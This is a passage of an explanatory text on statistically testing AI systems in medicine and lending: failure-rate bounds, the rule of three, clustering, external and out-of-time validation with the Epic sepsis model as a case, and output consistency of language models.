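Testers judge non-inferiority from a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated studies. Suppose the system flags 78% of cancers and the radiologist 80%, and the interval for the difference runs from 4.5 points worse to 0.5 points better. The whole interval lies within the five-point margin, so the system passes. If a smaller study found the same percentages but an interval from 9 points worse to 5 points better, the system would not pass. The difference would not be statistically significant, but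 that would only mean the study was too small to detect a difference.

Choosing the margin means judging how much harm is acceptable. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, then 600 of every 100,000 have it, and a five-point margin in sensitivity allows up to 30 more of those cancers to be missed. Whoever sets the margin should be able to explain how the women benefit in exchange for that risk.

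The margin must also be smaller than the benefit of whatever the system replaces. If a second radiologist raises the share of cancers found by eight percentage points, an eight-point margin would allow a replacement system that adds nothing. Comparing every new version with the original standard prevents losses from accumulating. If each version only had to come within five points of the last, the fourth replacement could be 20 points worse than the original practice without any version failing its test.

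### Counting failure-free tests

Some claims limit a failure rate instead of making a comparison. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a system for renewing prescriptions, like the one in a pilot in Utah, makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1% of cases. If the true failure rate is *p*, one renewal goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent renewals all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a system with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

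(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, this simplifies to

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

This shortcut is the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses the same derivation to plan small clinical studies.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
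|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The rule also works in reverse. If *n* tests produce no failures, 3 ÷ *n* is an upper limit on the true failure rate. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used this to plan a study of a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000, with 95% confidence. However, about 16 such problems were expected, so the study added a group of patients who did not get the drug. When some failures are inevitable, comparing two groups is more useful than testing for zero failures.

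The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing so clean a record. The probability that this particular system is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the system beforehand.

A clean record also depends on how hard people looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection was when a study reports zero harms. If reviewers notice only half of the dangerous renewals, 299 tests with no reported failures rule out a failure rate of 2%, not 1%.

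### When a test fails

One failure in 299 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. To keep it at 1%, the testers would have had to plan for 473 tests with one failure allowed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers systems that learn by trial and error, points out that the number of tests grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It recommends adding tests only while a pass is still achievable given the early results.

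Any extra tests have to be part of the original plan. Suppose testers intend to run 299 tests but, after seeing one failure, decide to run another 174 to reach 473. A system with a true failure rate of 1% gets through the first 299 tests cleanly about 5.0% of the time, and has one early failure followed by 174 clean tests about 2.6% of the time. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6% instead of the intended 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) avoids this with limits that remain valid however often testers look at the results, but this requires somewhat more tests.

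Fixing the fault that caused the failure doesn't make the old test record valid for the repaired system either, because that system is a new version and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

### Finding enough rare cases

The rule of three treats every case as a test, but only women with cancer can test a system's sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity near *s* to within *d* on either side, with 95% confidence, testers need about

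*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *d*²

true cases. For a sensitivity of 80%, give or take five points, that is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or 246 cancers. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, finding 246 takes about 41,000 women. Halving the uncertainty to 2.5 points quadruples both numbers, to 984 cancers and 164,000 women.

Those 41,000 women would include more than 40,700 without cancer, enough to measure a specificity near 90% to within about 0.3 percentage points. A large study can therefore measure the false-alarm rate very precisely but the rate of missed cancers only roughly. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) examines the same problem in systems that classify texts. With only 30 true cases and a measured sensitivity of 88%, the interval runs from 72% to 96%. Anglin's simulations also show that the simple formula above gives misleading intervals when true cases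 are few or sensitivity is very high, so it is better for planning a study than for reporting its results.

Showing non-inferiority takes even more cases. Suppose the system and the radiologist both find 80% of cancers, and the testers want an 80% chance of showing that the system is no more than five percentage points worse. If each reads mammograms from a different group of women, each group needs about 1,005 cancers. If both read the same mammograms and disagree on 10% of the cancers, about 314 are enough, because differences between the women's tumours no longer add variation to the comparison. Getting 314 cancers still requires screening about 52,000 women.

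Payments are much easier to collect. At one fraud per 1,000 payments, a test needs 246,000 payments to include 246 frauds, and Visa's network handles that many in about 24 seconds. The delay comes afterwards, while the bank waits for cardholders to dispute the frauds.

Hospitals can measure the system's sensitivity on cancers from their archives instead of screening tens of thousands of women, but they have to recalculate its precision for the rate of cancer in ordinary screening. If the archive contains only cancers that radiologists found at screening, the radiologists' sensitivity is automatically 100%, and the test can't show whether the system finds cancers they missed.

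### A thousand runs of one case

A developer could produce 1,000 results in an afternoon by running the system on the same mammogram 1,000 times. Those results would measure how consistent the system is on that mammogram, but they would provide little evidence of how it would perform on other women.

The same problem appears in a weaker form whenever tests come in clusters, such as several scans from one patient or many patients from one clinic. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured it with the design effect:

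design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

Here *m* is the number of results in each cluster, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results in the same cluster. *ρ* is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would provide about as much information.

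For 1,000 identical runs of one mammogram, *ρ* is 1, the design effect is 1,000 and the effective sample size is one. If the test instead used 1,000 women, 100 from each of ten clinics, results from the same clinic might have a correlation of only 0.05 because they share scanners and staff. The design effect would be 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 1,000 results would carry about as much information as 168 independent ones. If none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be roughly 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent results. The 1.8% figure is approximate, and testers have to estimate the correlation between failures from earlier studies because it can't be estimated from tests with no failures.

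Evaluations of language models often have this problem, because testers ask the same question several times or ask several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the uncertainty from clusters instead of single answers. *GYROval* (2026) adds that this correction becomes unreliable with fewer than about 50 clusters. For a mammogram system, 50 clinics with 20 women each would therefore be a much better test than ten clinics with 100 each. With the same correlation, the 50-clinic test would have an effective sample size of about 513.

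### Drawing tests from real use

These calculations assume that the test cases are drawn at random from the cases the system will meet. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) call the expected mix of cases the operational profile. They criticise standard benchmarks for ignoring it, since a fixed set of questions may be very different from what users ask.

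*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a system that uses language models to turn plain-English descriptions into formal engineering models. Across four language models, all 604 cases ended without a formal error. The paper concludes that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases from the same mixture, and correctly does not extend that figure to every description a user might type.

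When the mix differs in a known way, testers can reweight the results, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes. In the earlier mammogram example, testers who knew how the clinic's cancers divided between dense and less dense breasts could have predicted that sensitivity at the clinic would fall from 90% to 82.5%. Reweighting works only if the testers have modelled the mix correctly and tested enough cases of every kind. It cannot provide an error rate for a kind of case that was not tested.

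### What an average leaves out

Suppose the prescription system makes 50 errors in 10,000 renewals. In 49 of them, it sends a patient to a doctor unnecessarily, and in one it approves a tenfold overdose. The overall error rate of 0.5% is low, but it mostly reflects unnecessary referrals, which are a minor nuisance. One overdose in 10,000 renewals gives an upper limit of about 1 in 2,100 for the overdose rate, so the record is compatible with up to about 470 overdoses in a million renewals. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out more generally that a system can be reliable yet unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic.

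An average can also hide a high failure rate in a subgroup. A system that fails 10% of patients with kidney disease adds only 0.2 points to the overall failure rate if they make up 2% of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety staff can apply the rule of three to each age group or sex separately. Of 3,000 clean tests, perhaps 60 would involve patients with kidney disease. Testers could then rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more overall, but only 5% or more for those patients. To rule out 1% in each of ten groups, they need 299 clean tests per group, so they usually have to seek out patients from the small groups.

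Testers can't cover every combination of age, illness and scanner this way. They have to decide in advance which groups matter most, either because errors would harm those groups more or because there is some reason to expect the system to do worse on them.

### The limit on proving very low failure rates

Long before modern AI, engineers found that flight-control software could require more testing than was feasible. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

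Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because the most frequent faults appear first and each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and estimated that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last fault they had to remove.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If a program about which nothing was known beforehand runs for *t* hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Establishing a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore takes a billion failure-free hours of testing. A developer's good reputation adds limited evidence. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else is known about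 it, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11 in 12. That is encouraging for an ordinary product, but it is far too weak to establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

Butler and Finelli found that very low failure rates become testable when a system receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. Medicine and finance meet this condition, unlike aviation. A hospital may receive a few hundred mammograms a day, while a computer can score an archive of them overnight. But someone still has to establish the right answers. Ruling out a one-in-a-million rate of dangerous renewals requires pharmacists to check three million prescriptions. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, or about 55 years for one pharmacist working full time.

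### Adding evidence from before the tests

The usual reply to this limit is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Bayesian methods begin with a prior, a statement of how likely various failure rates are before testing, and update it with the results. But assessors can choose a convenient prior that already assumes most of what the tests were meant to prove. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk by limiting assessors to beliefs they can defend, and then using the least favourable prior that fits them.

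A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose an assessor has confidence *c*, before any tests, that a system practically never fails. In the least favourable case, the remaining probability all falls on a failure rate just above the limit *p*. Each clean test then makes the bad possibility a little less likely, and the assessor reaches 95% confidence when

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *c* ÷ [19 × (1 − *c*)].

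For a limit of 1%, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 75 clean tests, one who starts with 50% needs 293, and one who starts with 10% needs 512. Strong earlier evidence therefore cuts the number of tests by about three quarters, while a sceptic needs more tests than the rule of three requires.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the full method to self-driving cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The full method requires 69 million miles if assessors start with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they start with 10% confidence.

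They also calculated how much more testing is needed when the car changes or moves to another city. Every hospital faces the same question when it updates a model or buys one tested elsewhere. After 69 million clean miles in the first city, an assessor who is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous needs another 19 million miles there. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the first city required. A modest doubt about whether two places are alike can therefore cancel most of the benefit of the earlier record.

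The case for reliability depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list successful use in other settings, program code that has already passed detailed analysis, and the quality of the development process. For an opaque model, code analysis is mostly unavailable. Evidence of successful use elsewhere is available, but a hospital must then argue that the other settings resemble its own, and the driving example shows how much a little doubt about that can matter.

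More recent work finds that even a deliberately cautious calculation can be too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a classifier that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. It compares assessors who know whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm with assessors who know only the total number of failures. While there are no failures, both groups need the same number of tests. But if one failure follows a very long clean run, those who know its type could need about a thousand times as many further clean tests to regain their confidence as those who know only the total. This is because a good system might almost never make that kind of error, so seeing it once is strong evidence that the system is bad, and assessors who know only the total can't tell which kind occurred.

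The same paper relaxes the assumption that tests are independent. Confidence then rises with the first clean results but eventually falls as the clean run continues, because a very long run begins to suggest that the test conditions were easy. A payment system that has gone months without missing a fraud may not have been exposed to a new kind of fraud.

Well-chosen tests can provide more evidence than a longer run of routine ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly a clean result supports the claim that an AI model is safe. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model does so half as often. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers is then 77% as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one, so it is weak evidence of safety. But if an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe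 models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attack is nine times as likely from an acceptable model. Kaur calculates that this is as much evidence as roughly 4,400 routine prompts with no harmful answers. Testers must already know the attack's two success rates to make this calculation, and the result still wouldn't give the failure rate in ordinary use.

When no feasible number of tests is enough, designers can reduce what the tests have to cover. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that ruling out a one-in-a-billion failure rate by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If engineers can prove mathematically that the program is correct for all but one in 1,000 of the inputs it will meet, three million such runs on the remaining inputs are enough. Nobody can yet prove this for most of what a large neural network does, but a hospital can check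 the network's output against a simple rule. A rule that blocks any dose above the licensed maximum is short enough for engineers to verify completely, and it stops a tenfold overdose however rarely the model would have approved one.

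## Testing on records from other places, other people and later dates

Hospitals and lenders hold millions of cases with known outcomes, so the first large test of a finished model usually uses old records. Developers set aside some of their records before training and score the model on them afterwards. But these records come from the same hospitals or customers as the training data, so a good score is weak evidence that the model will work elsewhere. External validation uses records from places or organisations that did not supply the training data, and out-of-time testing uses records from a later period.

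### Running the test

Testers first fix the model's parameters, how it handles missing values and the score at which it raises an alarm. If they change that score after seeing the results, they need fresh records to test the adjusted model.

They then list the conditions that will vary in use and could affect the results. For a mammogram system, these include the make of X-ray machine, the women's ages and breast density, and how common cancer is. For a lender, they include the type of loan, the region and the state of the economy. Recording habits also belong on the list, because a ground truth taken from billing codes can change when a hospital changes how it bills.

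Next, testers obtain records for each condition and check that each set includes enough true cases and nobody from the training data. According to *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (2026), which covers systems that analyse tumour scans, a claim that a model works under fundamentally different conditions requires test data that differ in something like the scanner, the imaging protocol, the patients or the health system. Testing at a second hospital with the same machines and similar patients therefore adds less evidence than testing at one where both differ.

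Finally, they report the results for each condition separately. These invented results for a mammogram system show why:

| Clinic | Cancers | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 372 | 93% |
| B | 300 | 276 | 92% |
| C | 200 | 182 | 91% |
| D | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 890 | 89% |

A health authority that required 85% would approve this system on the pooled figure, even though the system would miss 40 of every 100 cancers at clinic D. The 95% confidence interval for clinic D runs from about 50% to 70%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall. If clinic D had supplied only ten cancers and the system had found six, the interval would run from about 26% to 88%, too wide to tell whether there was a problem at the clinic.

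Pooling records from several sites can also make a model look more accurate than it is at any one of them. Most studies of this kind report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. If disease is much more common at one hospital than another, a model can get a high pooled AUROC largely by identifying which hospital each record came from.

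### Shortcuts

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a model could predict pneumonia partly by recognising where an image came from. A model trained on both sets had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out images from the same two places, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

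The researchers also found that a neural network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. In the pooled test, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUROC of 0.86 without using any information about the patients' lungs. Ranking by hospital doesn't help within Indiana, because all the patients there come from one place.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, suggest that models for detecting COVID-19 learned differences between X-ray machines or in patients' positioning. Treatment can also be a shortcut. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) describes a public dataset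 in which 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, already had a chest tube. A model that relied on the tube would score well on this dataset but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

External validation often exposes a shortcut, but it can also miss one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that COVID-19 models that looked accurate failed in new hospitals. They also warned that some shortcuts still work elsewhere. If hospitals everywhere use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable images will pass at other hospitals without having learned much about lungs. Testers can check for this shortcut by scoring the model only on patients who had portable X-rays, since the type of machine can't help it there.

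### Equal scores, different models

A model can fail on new records even when nobody can identify a shortcut it relies on. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this can happen because many different models can fit the same training data equally well. In their example, several combinations of infection rate and length of illness fit the case counts from the first weeks of an epidemic about equally well, but predict very different peaks.

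Researchers trained several copies of the same model on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored nearly the same on held-out data but diverged under new conditions. For example, copies of a model that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina differed much more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

A developer might train five copies of a model that each score 90% on held-out photographs, then find that they score between 71% and 88% on photographs from a new camera. The held-out results give no reason to prefer one copy over another. Test results therefore apply only to the trained model that was tested, and a hospital that retrains the model with the same code and data has to repeat the test.

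### The Epic Sepsis Model

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

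Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was only 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the published figures work out as follows:

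| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alarms were false. Only 183 of the 843 cases it caught were in patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each one whose treatment the alarm might have sped up.

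Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The objection also doesn't affect the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold.

The definition of sepsis is a better explanation for the gap. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic developed the model on cases billed as sepsis and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could be credited with predicting sepsis that doctors had already spotted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores from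 after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. Because the two analyses measured different things, the change of hospital can't explain the whole drop to 0.63.

Other hospitals had mixed results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined eleven results for the original Epic sepsis model and got an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of them came from one study, in which individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two worst hospitals, at 0.54 and 0.56, accounted for 41% of that study's 807,000 encounters, so the model was nearly useless for a large share of the patients despite the higher pooled figure. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse in the hospitals that need it most,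 those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports. It also replaced the original weighted formula with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals could now tune the model on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had done this:

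| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Precision at that score | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the results at two of the systems and lower than those at the other two. The original model, running in the background on the same patients, scored only 0.65 to 0.84. The second version can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases. The thresholds also differed so much between hospitals that none could safely copy another's.

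The averages hide other weaknesses. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston. Its risk scores had an AUROC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, and the same scores had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.94 under two other official definitions. In about two thirds of the encounters, the emergency department sent the patient home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up 74% of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75. Much of the overall AUROC came from separating patients who were well enough to go home from those who weren't, which staff already do.

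Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local tuning at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alarms for every true one. When they judged predictions hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one. The second test is closer to what a nurse answering the alarms experiences. The model also raised false alarms for 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, but for fewer than 1% of those under 34.

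The second version is clearly better than the first at ranking patients, but most of its alarms are still false. Organisations are also slow to stop using a model after bad results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 were still using the first version.

### A model that held up at a second hospital

Some models do work well at other hospitals. Mount Sinai Hospital developed one that uses patient records and clinical notes to predict delirium, a state of sudden confusion common in older inpatients. OR Manager's *Machine learning quadruples delirium detection in hospitalized older adults* (2025) reports that the model was trained on admissions from 2016 to 2020 and went into live use there in March 2023. The hospital then ran it without retraining at Mount Sinai Morningside, whose patients were older and differed in race, diagnoses and rates of dementia. Yesil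 (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports an AUROC of 0.91 at Morningside, compared with 0.94 at the original hospital.

Precision was higher at the new hospital, at 25.9% compared with 19.4%. A slightly weaker model can have higher precision if the condition is more common. Even at the new hospital, about three in four flagged patients did not have delirium. Yesil takes the result as proof that such models can work in separate facilities without local tuning. It is good evidence for the second hospital, but both hospitals belong to one health system, and such hospitals often share software, forms and training. Since the model reads clinical notes, a hospital where nurses write them differently would be a harder test.

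### Testing again at every hospital

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so passing one external test can't establish that a model works. Youssef and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, add that developers now update models often, so an external study may describe a version that nobody uses any more. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test regularly while it is in use.

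The results for Epic's second version support their first point. A hospital that wants to catch 60% of sepsis cases can find the right threshold only from its own records. But local testing takes staff who can extract the data, check a sample of diagnoses against patients' charts and analyse the results. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. Each site would need its own study, and another after every update.

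Small hospitals face a harder limit because they have too few patients. The two critical access hospitals (a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals) in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need more than two years to collect the 246 cases required to measure a sensitivity near 80% to within five points. By then, the developer may well have replaced the model. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters for local training, which would take one of these hospitals around 20 years to accumulate.

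Small hospitals could pool their records with hospitals that have similar patients and equipment, and use their own cases only to check for a gross failure. A hospital with 50 sepsis cases can't tell 80% sensitivity from 75%, but it can tell 80% from 40%. External validation is therefore more important for small hospitals, since most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

Large hospitals also need results from testing elsewhere when they choose between products, because testing every candidate locally would be expensive. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes a sensible compromise in which the testing matches where the model will be used. A model that a hospital builds for itself mainly needs testing on that hospital's later patients, while one that a company sells nationally needs testing across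 many hospitals and a local check at each hospital that buys it.

### When only the date changes

A model's performance can also differ between groups of patients at the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from one institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran to January 2022. The two periods overlap, so the later date may not be the only cause, but a test on the first set alone would not have shown the drop.

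In lending, the date is often the main thing that changes. A credit-scoring model predicts whether a borrower will default, which often means falling 90 days behind on payments within a year or two. A lender might train a model on loans made in 2017, once their outcomes are known, and then test the unchanged model separately on loans made in 2019, 2020, 2021 and later. If the lender instead mixed all the years and held out a random tenth, loans from the same recession would appear in both the training and test data, and the test would measure how well the model predicts defaults in a recession it was trained on.

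Lenders often measure how well a model ranks borrowers with the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUROC − 1. In a downturn, the ranking can survive while the probabilities fail. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of borrowers in three bands:

| Band | Predicted defaults | Defaults in a calm year | Defaults in a downturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Medium risk | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| High risk | 10% | 10% | 20% |

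The AUROC is 0.71 in the calm year and 0.72 in the downturn, so a report on ranking alone would show a small improvement. But if the lender breaks even at a 6% default rate, the medium band was profitable in the calm year and lost money in the downturn. An out-of-time test of a credit model therefore has to check both calibration and ranking for each year.

### The pandemic and the rise in interest rates

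The pandemic years are a hard test because hardship led to default less often than usual. US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, yet missed payments fell, as the government sent people money and lenders let them postpone payments. Under the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, a lender that agreed to a postponement generally had to keep reporting the account as up to date if it was up to date beforehand. Some borrowers who would otherwise have defaulted therefore appear in the records as good customers.

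According to Federal Reserve figures, the share of credit card balances at commercial banks that were at least 30 days overdue fell from about 2.6% at the end of 2019 to about 1.5% in 2021, then rose above 3% in 2024. These figures measure late balances, not new defaults, but a model with the same error would have predicted too many defaults in 2021 and too few in 2024. Retraining it on 2021 data would have made it less accurate for 2024, because it would have predicted only about half the 2024 level.

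Keeping 2020 and 2021 as a separate test condition is more informative than deleting them as abnormal, because lenders can see how the model performs when the government supports borrowers. But if a lender accepted only its safest applicants in 2020, that year's low default rate partly reflects the lender's own caution.

Later loan records can also test how a model handles a change in interest rates. From 2009 to 2021 the Federal Reserve's main rate never went above 2.5%, and by mid-2023 it was over 5%. The monthly payment on a new 30-year mortgage of $300,000 is about $1,265 at 3% interest and $1,996 at 7%, so two applicants with identical credit files, one in 2021 and one in 2023, could face very different payments. Data from the low-rate years contain almost no examples of this effect. As with D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic curves, several models could fit those years equally well but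 give different predictions for what happens when rates double. Testing them on loans made in 2022 and 2023 can show which predict better. Variable-rate loans are especially useful for this, because borrowers who had already fixed a low rate were shielded from the rise.

Some lenders now measure stability over time directly. In 2024 the consumer lender Home Credit ran a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, that calculated each model's Gini coefficient for every week of applications and fitted a straight line through the results. The final score was

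average Gini + 88 × min(0, *a*) − 0.5 × *s*,

where *a* is the weekly slope of the line and *s* is the standard deviation of the weekly results around it. Take a model with an average Gini of 0.60 that loses 0.001 a week, and another that stays level at 0.55. If *s* is 0.02 for both, the first scores 0.502 and the second 0.54, so the steadier model wins despite its lower average.

The formula can reward making a model worse. Over a year, the first model's Gini falls from about 0.626 to 0.574. If its developer deliberately weakened it in the early weeks so that its Gini was 0.574 throughout, its score would rise to 0.564 and it would win, although no borrower would get a better decision. A lender choosing between models should look at the weekly results themselves, and at whether the predicted default probabilities were accurate in each period.

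## Repeating the same case and changing its details

A test on past records usually scores each case once, in its original wording. That is enough for a conventional credit score, which is always the same for the same figures. But a language model can give different advice when asked about the same patient twice, and a typing error or a change of tone can also alter its advice. Testers check for the first problem by running an identical case many times, and for the second with a stress test, which changes inputs or conditions to find where performance breaks down.

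Some changes to a case should not change the answer, such as listing the same symptoms in a different order. Others should, such as adding a danger sign to a patient's message or removing a payslip from a loan file. Testers need both kinds, because a system that told every patient to see a doctor within two days would pass every test that only added typing errors to messages, yet it would also tell heart attack patients to wait.

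### Why identical cases get different answers

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, its answers to the same question often differ. This happens because servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes how the computer rounds its calculations. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ.

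*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. Many of those answers may have meant the same thing, and a hospital or bank needs to know how often the decision changes.

### A score for consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a way to measure this for AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. They run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The task's outcome consistency is

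(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent passes in 80% of runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

| Chance of passing each run | Outcome consistency | Chance of eight passes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% |
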